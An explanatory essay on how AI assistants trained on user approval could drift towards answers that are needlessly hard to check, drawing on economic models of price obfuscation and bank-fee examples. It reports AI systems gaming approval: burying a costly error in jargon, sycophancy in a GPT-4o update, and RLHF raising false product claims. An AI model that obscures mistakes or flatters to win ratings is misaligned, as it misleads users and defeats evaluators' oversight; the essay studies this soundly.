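# Strategic Obfuscation in AI Assistants Trained on User Approval

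## What is strategic obfuscation, and what does it mean to train an assistant on approval?

Strategic obfuscation means making something take more time or effort to find, understand or check than it needs to, when a reward keeps this going, whether or not anyone intends it. Economists developed the idea to explain why some shops and banks have prices that are hard to work out. It is also relevant to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained partly on approval. People rate an assistant's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more common. People who cannot easily check an answer may approve it anyway, so an assistant could drift towards answers that are harder to check than they need to be, for much the same reason that a bank might leave its fee schedule confusing.

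### A bank's fee schedule

Someone who wants to open a checking account may struggle to find out what it will cost. American customers paid more than $36 billion in fees on checking and savings accounts in 2006, according to *Bank Fees* (2008), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO staff posed as customers at 185 branches and asked for account documents. They could not get a full list of fees at 22% of the branches or find one on half of the institutions' websites, although federal rules require banks to disclose this information. GAO picked the branches for variety, so the percentages do not generalize to all banks. Economists use the term "search cost" for the time and effort it takes to obtain one more price, product or answer for comparison.

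A customer who gets the documents still has to read them. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Benefits of Uniform Checking Account Disclosures* (2015) reports that the median length of checking-account disclosures at the largest US banks was 40 pages. Reading them imposes a comprehension cost, which is the time and effort it takes to judge the quality of something already in hand. With assistants, this is usually the cost that matters, because a user can get a second answer in seconds by asking again or asking a different model, but working out which answer is right may take an afternoon.

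In one example from *A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012), a bank chooses how complicated to make its fees for overdrafts, low balances, cash machines and wire transfers, and so how long a customer needs to estimate the monthly bill. The model divides the time it takes to learn a seller's price into τ + t, where τ is unavoidable, like the drive to the shop, and t is the time the seller adds. When the task is to understand a subject, τ corresponds to intrinsic complexity, the difficulty the subject has even when someone explains it as clearly as possible, and only difficulty added beyond that is obfuscation.

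A customer given forty pages about a bank account can't tell how much of the length is there because accounts are complicated and how much because nobody at the bank stood to gain by shortening it. One way to find out is to rewrite the material and see whether it becomes easier to understand. Pew commissioned an experiment that did this with a nationally representative sample. Half the participants compared accounts using summary boxes with uniform layout and wording, while the other half used boxes that differed from one another. People with the uniform boxes found the information faster and understood the fees better, so some of the difficulty came from the presentation rather than the accounts.

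That makes it obfuscation, but not necessarily strategic obfuscation, since banks might use different layouts just because they have different lawyers. To call the confusion strategic, we have to show that the banks gain from it, which depends a good deal on how buyers react. A naive buyer infers nothing when something is hidden or complicated, while a warier buyer who cannot get a fee list assumes that the fees are bad and leaves.

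### One flawed answer, written twice

Now suppose that the customer asks an assistant instead. She overdraws her account about twice a month and is choosing between two accounts. Account A costs $12 a month and charges nothing for overdrafts. Account B has no monthly fee but charges $35 for each overdraft, so it would cost her about $70 a month. The assistant mistakenly recommends Account B.

The plain version of the wrong answer is, "Account B is cheaper. Account A costs $12 a month, and Account B has no monthly fee." The customer has a fair chance of noticing that this answer leaves out overdrafts, which she had mentioned.

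The buried version is four paragraphs long. It opens with the "effective cost of ownership", compares interest tiers, wire charges and card replacement, remarks that "overdraft-related costs may vary with individual usage", and concludes that Account B "offers stronger overall value for most customer profiles". It makes the same recommendation and leaves out the same $70. But the customer has to get through the jargon, ignore the fees that do not apply to her, and notice that the remark about overdrafts was given in place of a number.

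Researchers can create flaws of this sort deliberately. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model take good answers, delete one essential detail from each, and smooth the surrounding text to hide the gap. In one case, the model deleted the condition from a database command meant to remove inactive accounts, so that the command would remove every account. The model also rated how hard each error would be for a general reader to spot.

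An evaluator is whoever approves or rejects an answer, whether a paid annotator, a user, or a model standing in for them. Approval is the evaluator's favourable signal, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or an accepted edit. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators recognise as wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 evaluators catch the mistake in the plain version and 30 catch it in the buried one, giving detection rates of 80% and 30%. Those who miss the mistake rely on their prior trust, which is how strongly they believed the answer was good before they checked it. If prior trust is high enough that all of them approve, the plain version gets 20 approvals and the buried version gets 70. If it is low, burying the mistake may gain nothing, because people who distrust the assistant can reject four paragraphs of jargon without finding the mistake in them.

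### How approval becomes training

The standard method for training an assistant on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a procedure that can be summarized in four steps.

1. **Sample answers.** The developer gives the model a question and has it write two or more answers.
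2. **Collect approvals.** An evaluator picks the better answer, or rates each one. The developer repeats this over a large and varied set of questions.
3. **Fit a reward model.** This is a second model, which learns to predict approval. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.
4. **Update the model.** The assistant writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Then the cycle repeats.

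The third step usually uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the evaluators' choices.

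The formula has no term for correctness, which affects the score only through the evaluators' choices, to the extent that they noticed it. If most of them preferred the buried answer about the bank accounts, a well-fitted reward model will reproduce their mistake and score that answer above the plain one. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in the data is often just better than the alternatives shown, not correct in any absolute sense, and that sometimes every alternative is wrong.

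Approval is only one part of training. Developers also train models to imitate good example answers, and for mathematics and code they increasingly use programs to check answers and reward only those that pass. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several factors that the company considers when it sets rewards for ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The worry about obfuscation is greatest for questions like the bank customer's, where no program can check the answer and the reward has to depend on someone's impression of it.

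### Annotators, users and stand-ins

Annotator feedback comes from people the developer pays to judge answers, while user feedback comes from people using the product. The two differ in what the evaluator knows and how much control the developer has.

An annotator follows written guidelines, usually compares two answers side by side, and can get more time or a second opinion if the developer pays for it. But the annotator does not have the problem that prompted the question. The bank customer knows how often she overdraws and will eventually see the charges, but if she rates the answer at all, she will probably click the thumbs-up today, before the charges arrive at the end of the month.

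*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta combined the two sources for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. Meta also built models to predict whether users would continue the chat within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment. These signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering, and Meta used only two, continuing the chat and the thumbs-up, to help select training examples. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) instead puts user signals at the centre. It proposes training on heart reactions, on the grounds that they are plentiful enough, unambiguous, and correlated with longer-term satisfaction.

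The weight that training gives to users' approval can visibly change how an assistant behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

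Users often know things that nobody else does, so they are not simply worse judges. Their written complaints also carry far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise answers that users had objected to in real conversations, with and without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% with the objection and 26% without it.

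The same experiments are less encouraging about using models in place of human evaluators. The researchers took the cases where only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model to judge which revision was better. For the larger model's revisions of real conversations, the judge chose the repaired answer just 34% of the time, though this figure is shaky because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic labels of what counted as repaired. For errors the researchers had planted, where agreement was high, the judge chose the repaired answer 54.6% of the time. These cases were selected for difficulty, but the concern is with flaws that are hard to see, and replacing people with a model does not remove that difficulty.

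### Why nobody has to intend it

Obfuscation can be strategic without anyone planning it. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasoning or motive behind their choices. His passage opens the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023). Imagine banks that format their fee schedules at random. If customers of the confusing banks compare less and pay more, those banks will prosper, and after some years confusing schedules will be common and look planned to an observer.

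Similarly, a model's answers vary, and if those that happen to be harder to check score higher, training makes answers like them more frequent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Intent requires that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. Strategic obfuscation requires the incentive but not the intent. *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception in a similar way. Users' false beliefs must systematically promote some outcome in the system's training or functioning, but the system need not have the goal of producing them.

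Emoji use by Meta's AI characters jumped in the eleventh and twelfth versions, though nobody seems to have intended it. A reward model built from user traffic favoured the twelfth version in more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement among real users fell. Nie and colleagues call this reward overfitting. Meta brought emoji use back down by changing its annotation guidelines and data. Needless difficulty is harder to count than emojis, so a developer could miss it for longer.

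But Carroll and colleagues note that a system may never act on an incentive, because it had too little data or training, or because training settled on another way of scoring well. Unclear answers can also have causes other than reward. Models first learn by imitating human writing, so an assistant may write like a bank because its training text contained many fee schedules and other bank documents. This would still be obfuscation, but it would be strategic only if approval helped sustain it. The comparison with markets is also limited, because no one sets the rewards in a market, whereas a developer who spots a bad habit can change the reward or withdraw the model.

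### Falsehood, flattery and honest difficulty

Obfuscation is easy to confuse with other faults, such as falsehood. A false claim can be clear, like "Account B charges nothing for overdrafts", which a reader can refute by checking the fee schedule. An obfuscated answer may contain no false sentences, and even a correct answer can be needlessly hard to check.

Training on approval can also produce plain falsehoods. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested a small model as a shopping assistant before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. When the model's information showed that a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. Obfuscation is useful only when checking a claim is possible but takes effort. These shoppers could see only the price, so a flat assertion would work on them just as well.

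Liang and colleagues also list several kinds of slippery language, including weasel words ("may help in some cases"), empty rhetoric, and paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead. The buried answer about the bank accounts has some of each. But these labels are a poor measure of obfuscation. When people sorted answers into the categories, their agreement was 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is much easier to measure how long readers take to find a known error and how many of them find it.

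Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, by agreeing with their stated beliefs or flattering them, even at the expense of the truth. A sycophantic answer can be short and transparent. If the customer says she is leaning towards Account B, the assistant can simply reply, "Good choice!" Changing what she says distinguishes the two faults. If she leaned towards Account A instead, the sycophantic answer would change to support Account A, while the buried answer would still recommend Account B at the same length. One answer can have both faults.

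Some answers are long because the question is intrinsically complex. Suppose the number of overdrafts depends on the order in which the bank processes each day's payments. A correct answer may then need a page and a worked example, and shortening it would make it wrong or harder to verify. The one-word answer "B" would give the customer nothing to check. Length can be a means of obfuscation, but the test is always whether another version with the same content would have taken less effort to judge.

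All of this concerns the answer that a user reads. Many models also produce reasoning before they answer, often out of the user's sight. Researchers study separately, with different evidence, whether that reasoning is faithful and whether models behave differently when monitored. A model with entirely legible reasoning could still give the bank customer four vague paragraphs.

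## Why would a firm make its own price hard to find?

A bank that makes its fees hard to find risks customers assuming that the fees are bad. According to what economists call the unravelling argument, every seller except the worst should therefore disclose voluntarily, because buyers take silence as bad news. If this held for banks, GAO's staff would have obtained a fee list from every branch they visited, but they did not.

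### Why hiding should fail

Suppose that accounts at four banks cost a typical customer $10, $20, $30 and $40 a month. Each bank can prove its cost or say nothing. If all four say nothing, customers expect to pay the average, $25. The $10 bank then gains by disclosing, which raises the average among the silent banks to $30. Customers now overestimate the $20 bank's cost, so it discloses too, and then the $30 bank does the same. Only the $40 bank stays silent, and customers can work out its cost anyway.

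Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist. Suppose a seller packs apples in boxes that can hold up to 100. If the label says "at least six", customers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven". Customers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best to print the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not falsify them. The buyer treats every omission as bad news, so the salesman tells her everything that matters to her decision.

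The argument depends on the strong assumptions that sellers' statements are true, buyers can check them for free, and communicating them costs almost nothing. Grossman describes a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers and might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain the contribution properly. The claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is much shorter, but nobody can check it.

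Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. In his model, if she can take in only some of the facts, the salesman presents as many of the most favourable ones as she can absorb, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. A customer with patience for three of a bank's twelve fees would see the three that make the bank look best. She wouldn't exactly be fooled, because she would assume that the other nine were no better, but she wouldn't learn what they were.

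### How wasting a customer's time can pay

Ellison and Wolitzky start from the fact that forty pages of fee disclosures take time to read, even if they are all true. Banks as a group would like fees to be hard to compare, since customers who compare less pay more. But if banks could agree to confuse their customers, they could just as well agree to raise their prices. It is harder to explain why a single bank, acting alone, would make its own fees slow to read.

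In the model, several firms sell the same product to two kinds of buyers. Costless searchers learn every price automatically, perhaps because they are experts or enjoy shopping. Costly searchers visit firms one at a time in random order, and learning a firm's price takes an unavoidable time τ plus any time t the firm adds. They cannot see t before they visit, but they know what to expect on average. They can go back and buy from a firm they visited earlier.

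The displeasure of spending a total time T on shopping is g(T). Ellison and Wolitzky assume that g is convex, meaning that each further hour is more unpleasant than the one before. A buyer who has already spent time T₀ compares two quantities before visiting another firm:

- the expected saving from one more quote, given the best price she has found so far
- the extra displeasure of the visit, which on average is g(T₀ + τ + t) − g(T₀)

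She keeps searching if the saving is larger than the extra displeasure of another visit. Because g is convex, that extra displeasure grows with T₀, so a firm that wastes her time makes her next visit, to a rival, more unpleasant.

Prices differ across firms even though the product is the same. A firm can charge a low price and win the costless searchers, or charge a high price and rely on sales to the costly searchers who happen to visit it first. No single price can last, because if every firm charged it, any of them could win all the costless searchers by charging slightly less. So firms spread their prices over a range, and F(p) is the probability that a firm charges p or less.

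The firm charging the highest price in that range sells only to costly searchers who came to it first, since costless searchers always find something cheaper. If its price is below the monopoly price (the price a firm with no rivals would choose), it would like to charge these buyers more. But they are only just willing to buy, so they would leave to get another quote if it raised only its price. Adding only search time would gain it nothing, because they were going to buy anyway.

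So the firm adds a little search time, which makes the next visit slightly more unpleasant, and raises its price by little enough that buyers still stay. Ellison and Wolitzky call this a "double deviation". Some firm can always profit from it while the top price is below the monopoly price, so in equilibrium the top price has to reach the monopoly price. A firm would not want to charge more than that, even to buyers who had nowhere else to go.

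Buyers in this model are rational, but their suspicion doesn't punish the firm as it does in the unravelling argument, because by the time a buyer discovers that a firm is slow, she has also learned its price. The wasted time keeps her from learning the other firms' prices. A monopolist has no competitors whose prices she could learn, so it has no motive to obfuscate in this model.

### A market with two firms

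The numbers are easy to work out for a small market. Two firms have no production costs. Each buyer wants one unit and will pay up to 1 for it, so the monopoly price is 1. Half the buyers are costless searchers. Ellison and Wolitzky's formula for the price distribution then becomes

F(p) = 1 − 0.5(1/p − 1), for prices between 1/3 and 1.

A firm that charges 1 sells only to the costly searchers who visit it first, a quarter of all buyers, and earns 0.25. If it charges 1/3, it wins all the costless searchers as well, sells to three quarters of the buyers, and again earns 0.25. The formula makes every price in between equally profitable, so neither firm has a reason to prefer one price over another.

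The average quote is about 0.549, so a buyer who has just heard a price of 1 expects to save about 0.451 by getting a second quote. Suppose both firms take the same total time T = τ + t, and let g(T) = T + 0.1T², which is only slightly convex. Two conditions must hold.

1. **A buyer quoted 1 must not want a second quote.** The second visit costs her g(2T) − g(T), which is T + 0.3T². This has to be at least 0.451, so T must be at least about 0.402.
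2. **Buyers must be willing to make a first visit.** They expect to pay 0.549 for something worth 1, so the visit is worth 0.451 to them. Its cost, T + 0.1T², cannot be more than that, so T can be at most about 0.432.

The total search time has to lie between 0.402 and 0.432 whatever τ is, and the firms supply the part that τ does not.

| Unavoidable time τ | Prices if firms cannot obfuscate | Time t that firms add if they can | Prices if firms can obfuscate |
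|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 to 0.73 | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 to 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.23 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.23 | 0.30 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 1 |

Suppose websites replace shops and τ falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If firms could not obfuscate, the top price would fall from 0.73 to 0.23. Firms that can obfuscate add 0.2 more delay of their own, which keeps prices the same.

The double deviation is small in these numbers. With the values in the bottom row and no obfuscation yet, a second visit costs a buyer 0.103. If the most expensive firm adds 0.1 to its search time, the next visit costs her 0.105, so the firm can charge 0.002 more, which is less than 1% of its price. But the same opportunity remains at each new top price until the top price has more than quadrupled.

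With τ at 0.1, each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.057. The costly searchers' average gain, after search costs, falls from about 0.77 to at most 0.03. Costless searchers lose no time, but they pay 0.451 on average instead of 0.103. The costly searchers lose nearly all their gain partly because the example uses a simple form of demand, in which somebody who pays 1 for a thing worth 1 gains nothing. Ellison and Wolitzky mostly assume that people buy more when the price is lower. Under that assumption, even a buyer who pays the monopoly price gains something, and the range of possible search times is wider.

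Having more costless searchers can lower prices but increase obfuscation for the other buyers. If three quarters of buyers were costless searchers, the average quote would fall to 0.324. A second quote would then be worth more to someone who had been quoted 1, so firms would have to waste more of her time to keep her from seeking it, and total search time would rise to between 0.576 and 0.635. Costly searchers would be better off overall, even though they would spend longer at each firm.

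### How much depends on the assumptions

The model requires some convexity, though a little is enough. One reason to expect it is that people value free time more when they have less of it left. Another, which a referee suggested to Ellison and Wolitzky, is the sunk-cost fallacy, where people who have already spent a long time shopping become reluctant to let the total grow. But shopping can also get easier with practice. Someone who has struggled through one bank's fee schedule may know what to look for in the next. If that effect is strong enough, a long first visit makes the second one easier, and firms would deter comparison better by keeping visits short.

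Buyers in the model also never leave before hearing the price. If a firm can add delay at no cost and no buyer leaves, it has no reason to stop. Ellison and Wolitzky point out that Bank of America would not gain by cutting its customer service staff to one person, because callers would hang up.

Obfuscation may also cost the firm something, if only in calls from confused customers. It is free when the firm simply doesn't do something helpful, like posting a list of fees. But mattress makers give the same mattress a different name for each store that sells it, which means paying for separate labels. When obfuscation has a cost, Ellison and Wolitzky find that the firms with the lowest prices do none of it and the firm with the highest price does the most. The pattern in between can be irregular, so a regulator cannot assume that a seller with more complicated pricing is always more expensive.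 They suspect that such costs explain why real markets do not look as bad as the simplest version of the model, where obfuscation cancels every improvement in search technology.

### When a slow visit suggests that the next will be slow too

Ellison and Wolitzky have another model, in which buyers do not tire. Another hour of shopping is no more of a burden after a long search than after a short one, but no buyer knows at the start how long getting a quote has to take. Someone who has never renovated a house cannot tell whether a three-hour meeting with a contractor is normal.

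Suppose the buyer expects each contractor to pad the meeting by an hour. After three hours with one contractor, she infers that two were necessary and expects the next contractor to take three hours as well. If the first contractor stretches the meeting to four hours, she infers that three were necessary and expects the next one to take four. The extra hour makes other contractors look slower than they are. Economists call this signal-jamming, because the firm interferes with the evidence the buyer learns from.

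In equilibrium, buyers expect the padding and allow for it, so they are not fooled. But the contractors cannot stop padding. If one of them did, the customer would still subtract the expected hour from the time the quote took, conclude that quotes are quick to get in this market, and go and get another.

Firms tend to add more delay than they usually need, because they have to discourage further search even when quotes turn out to be very quick to get. With that much delay, high prices might keep buyers out of the market, so equilibria with very high prices can disappear. Prices may then settle below the monopoly price, but Ellison and Wolitzky find that buyers can still end up worse off, because the time they waste outweighs the money they save.

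### When buyers can see the obstacle

In both of these models, buyers find out that a firm is slow only by visiting it. In *Ordered Search and Equilibrium Obfuscation* (Wilson, 2008), buyers who know beforehand that a firm is slow go elsewhere, but the firm can profit from being avoided.

Two firms first choose how hard they are to find. Everyone sees these choices, and then the firms set prices. As before, half the buyers search for free and the product is worth 1 to everybody. If both firms are easy to find, all buyers compare them, and competition pushes the price down to cost, which is zero, so neither firm makes any money.

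Now firm B makes itself so hard to find that costly searchers don't bother with it. They all go to firm A, which can charge them up to 1 without losing them. Firm A now has less reason to cut its price to attract the costless searchers, so firm B can win many of them without setting a very low price. In Wilson's formulas, firm A earns 0.5 at an average price of about 0.85, and firm B earns 0.25 at an average price of about 0.69. Firm A would only hurt itself by telling its customers where firm B is.

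Wilson's example is Direct Line, a British insurer that withdrew from every price comparison site for car insurance and advertised heavily that it had done so, while presenting itself as cheap. The popular explanation was that it wanted to avoid paying commission, but Wilson cites commentators who thought the savings too small to justify the cost. This is only one case, and there are other possible readings of it besides Wilson's.

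The strategy works only if the firm commits to it before firms set prices, for example by choosing an obscure location or running a national advertising campaign. If firms choose their search costs and prices simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which neither obfuscates and both charge zero. A firm that obfuscated would lose customers, because its rival would not have raised prices in response. In Wilson's model, the obfuscating firm also charges the lower price, whereas in Ellison and Wolitzky's model obfuscation tends to go with high prices.

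### When buyers do not think about what is missing

The models so far assume that everyone draws sensible conclusions from what they see, but many bank customers probably don't. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) study markets with naive buyers and explain why a competitor may not try to win these buyers by pointing out a firm's hidden costs.

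A hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost Hilton nothing. If no guest thinks about the extras when booking, competition pushes the price of the room down to $80, because Hilton earns the other $20 later.

A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 for a room, includes the extras for free, and runs advertisements warning people about Hilton's prices. A guest who understands the warning can avoid paying for Hilton's extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi instead of parking a car. If this inconvenience costs her $10, a night in Hilton's $80 room costs her $90 in all, so she still chooses Hilton over Transparent. Transparent has taught her how to save money and gained nothing, while Hilton has lost $20 of revenue. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

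Hiding the price works only if enough buyers are naive. Hilton can charge $20 for the extras and sell them only to naive guests, or charge $10 and sell them to everybody, since no one gains by avoiding them at that price. If the naive share is α, the high price brings in $20α per guest and the low price $10, so the high price is better when α is more than one half. In general, the hidden-price equilibrium exists when the naive share is greater than the cost of avoiding the extra divided by the highest price the firm can charge for it. Below that ratio, there is an equilibrium in which firms disclose their prices and everyone buys the extras.

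If 80% of guests are naive, competition sets the room price at $84. Naive guests pay $104 in total, while wary guests pay $84 and put up with $10 worth of inconvenience. The naive guests subsidize the wary ones, so the people best placed to complain about the system have a reason to like it. Hilton would be better off without its wary guests but usually cannot tell them apart from the naive ones.

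Gabaix and Laibson show that this kind of hiding survives only when wary buyers can avoid the extra fairly easily. If they couldn't, Hilton would no longer be a bargain for them, and an honest rival could attract them. A customer who has paid a fee several times may start to avoid it, and Gabaix and Laibson expect any particular hidden fee to fade over time. But new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new fees. Buyers can also be naive in other ways, as in a 2006 model by the economist Ran Spiegler, where they judge a product on just one of its many features.

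Gabaix and Laibson accept the conclusion of the unravelling argument, that rational buyers would assume a hidden price is high. They also remark that a rational buyer would infer that a firm which deliberately makes itself hard to search has something to hide. This conflicts with Ellison and Wolitzky less than it seems, because the remark holds if the buyer can notice the firm's effort in time to act on it, and in Ellison and Wolitzky's model she notices only after she has spent the time searching.

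### Is being hard to judge the same as being hard to find?

Most of this theory concerns search costs, whereas the main difficulty for people who use an AI assistant is understanding its answers. But Ellison and Wolitzky say that the time in their model can include time spent learning a product's quality. If so, a bank customer who has worked through four paragraphs of jargon from one assistant may not want to do the same with another.

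But search costs and comprehension costs can have opposite effects. In *Search and Competition with Flexible Investigations* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021), a buyer faces one cost to visit a firm and another for each feature she inspects there, such as a bicycle's seat or handlebars. Higher visit costs raise prices and profits, while higher inspection costs lower prices and may even leave buyers better off. A buyer who sees a high price can decide that the bicycle isn't worth inspecting, so firms have to charge less to keep her interested. Higher inspection costs don't change firms' profits, because their power over her comes entirely from the cost of visiting another firm.

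Jain and Whitmeyer assume that every firm's product has the same inspection cost and that no firm can change it, so they do not settle whether one firm could gain by making its own product harder to judge. They also cite a 2012 model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which prices rise when offers are harder to evaluate. The result that search costs raise prices is not enough to show that an assistant would gain from answers that are hard to check, because an assistant seeking approval is more like a seller whose buyer already has the product and only has to approve it.

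## When does someone who needs a yes gain by being hard to judge?

Ellison and Wolitzky's slow firms profit because tired shoppers don't go on to their rivals. A financial adviser who recommends a single account, by contrast, only needs the customer to say yes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) studies what happens when someone in this position can make a proposal harder to judge. The extra difficulty helps him if the customer trusts him enough to say yes without checking, but otherwise he can lose her approval. Unlike the hotel guests who forget about parking fees, nobody in the model is naive.

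### The adviser's choices and the customer's check

The adviser makes two choices in private. He picks a good account or a bad one, and he either simplifies or complicates its description. The customer reads the description, forms an impression, and accepts the account or keeps the one she has.

- The customer gets w(G) from a good account, w(B) from a bad one, and w₀ from keeping her current account, where w(G) > w₀ > w(B).
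- The adviser gets v(G) if she accepts a good account and v(B) if she accepts a bad one, where v(B) > v(G) > 0. He gets nothing if she refuses.

So he would rather sell her the bad account, perhaps because it pays a higher commission, but only if she will take it.

The customer's impression is wrong with probability χ, which ranges from 0, where she always judges correctly, to 0.5, where her judgment is no better than a coin toss. χ depends partly on the adviser and partly on things he doesn't control, such as how complex the account is and how much time she has. If he complicates the description, high values of χ become more likely, but he can't choose the exact value. She knows χ because she knows how hard she finds the description, but she can't tell how much of the difficulty he added.

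She accepts if her belief that the account is good reaches an approval bar, ω:

ω = (w₀ − w(B)) / (w(G) − w(B))

Suppose a good account would save her $100 a year compared with her current one, and a bad account would cost her $100 more. Then ω is 100/200, or 0.5, and she accepts if the account is at least as likely to be good as bad. If a bad account would instead cost her $300 more than her current one, ω would rise to 300/400, or 0.75.

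Before reading, she believes that the account is good with probability μ, her prior trust. Assume for now that she infers nothing from the complexity itself. By Bayes' rule, her belief after reading is

- μ(1 − χ) / [μ(1 − χ) + (1 − μ)χ] if her impression is good
- μχ / [μχ + (1 − μ)(1 − χ)] if her impression is bad.

When χ is low, reading moves her belief a long way. When χ is 0.5, both formulas give μ, and she has learned nothing.

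### The same difficulty at high and low trust

Suppose the customer's trust starts at 80%, and she accepts if it is at least 50% after she reads the account. If χ, the chance that she misreads the account, is 0.1, a bad impression lowers her trust to 31% and she refuses. If χ is 0.3, a bad impression lowers it only to 63%, so she still accepts. The threshold is 0.2, where a bad impression leaves her trust at exactly 50%. Below the threshold, a bad account gets a yes only if she misreads it, which happens less than 20% of the time. At the threshold, its chance of a yes jumps to 100%, because she accepts whatever her impression.

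She isn't being careless. Four in five accounts are good, so if she misreads more than a fifth of them, a bad impression is more likely to be her mistake than a sign of a bad account.

Now suppose her trust is 0.3. She would refuse an account she knew nothing about, so she needs a good impression she can rely on. If χ is 0.1, a good impression raises her belief to 79%. If χ is 0.4, it raises her belief only to 39%, and she refuses. The dividing line here is χ = 0.3, above which she refuses every account.

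The table gives the chance that she says yes.

| Chance of misreading (χ) | Good account, trust 0.8 | Bad account, trust 0.8 | Good account, trust 0.3 | Bad account, trust 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 15% | 85% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator may approve work that contains a buried mistake because they never notice it. In this model, a difficult description can also lead a customer to approve even when she notices something that looks wrong. If she finds the description hard enough and trusts the adviser enough, she attributes her doubts to her own misunderstanding.

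### Why good advisers complicate and bad ones simplify

Asriyan and colleagues find that middling levels of trust are the only ones at which advisers with good accounts describe them clearly and those with bad accounts obscure them.

A customer who trusts her adviser is already willing to accept the good account he offers, so reading closely can change her answer only if she misunderstands and refuses. Similarly, a politician with a sound tax reform and enough support to pass it may not want voters to study a text they could misread. But a politician with a bad reform and no support can succeed only if voters read the proposal and mistakenly think it is good, so he has to make it readable enough for them to rely on what they read.

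The size of these effects depends on how much control the adviser has over χ. For their charts, Asriyan and colleagues assume that χ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at 0 and 0.5. The curve is centred on 0.2 if the adviser simplifies and on 0.3 if he complicates. These curves imply the following chances of a yes when the bar is 0.5.

| | Adviser simplifies | Adviser complicates |
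|---|---|---|
| Good account, trust 0.8 | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| Bad account, trust 0.8 | 60.7% | 72.4% |
| Good account, trust 0.3 | 57.9% | 46.1% |
| Bad account, trust 0.3 | 10.9% | 9.8% |

When trust is high, complicating helps both kinds of account, but it adds about 12 percentage points for the bad one and just over 1 for the good one. When trust is low, simplifying helps both, adding about 12 points for the good account and about 1 for the bad one. The surprising choices, complicating a good account and simplifying a bad one, therefore gain the adviser little. Asriyan and colleagues treat complicating and simplifying as free. If complicating cost the adviser even 2% of what he earns on a good account, he wouldn't do it at a trust of 0.8, while an adviser with a bad account might still find it worthwhile.

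With the same curves, the advisers' choices change with trust as follows.

- **Below 0.37:** everyone simplifies.
- **From 0.37 to 0.44:** advisers with good accounts simplify, and those with bad accounts complicate some of the time.
- **From 0.44 to 0.63:** advisers with good accounts simplify and those with bad accounts complicate.
- **From 0.63 to 0.70:** advisers with bad accounts complicate, and more than one choice by those with good accounts is consistent with equilibrium.
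- **Above 0.70:** everyone complicates.

In the middle ranges, the customer should treat complexity as a warning, and in the full model she does. At trust levels of 0.3 and 0.8, advisers with good and bad accounts make the same choice, so she can't infer quality from complexity, and the assumption that she doesn't is correct. Good accounts are never complicated while bad ones are simple, because the adviser with the bad account always has more to gain from complicating it.

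### Where the trust comes from

The customer's trust also has to be justified, meaning that it matches the share of accounts that really are good. This rules out complete trust. If she accepted everything, the adviser would offer only bad accounts, and she would be wrong to accept them. If she were very suspicious, he would do better with good accounts, because bad ones would rarely get past her. In between is a level of trust at which he earns the same from either, and there he offers a mixture. (There is also an equilibrium in which every account is bad and she refuses them all, but then nothing happens.)

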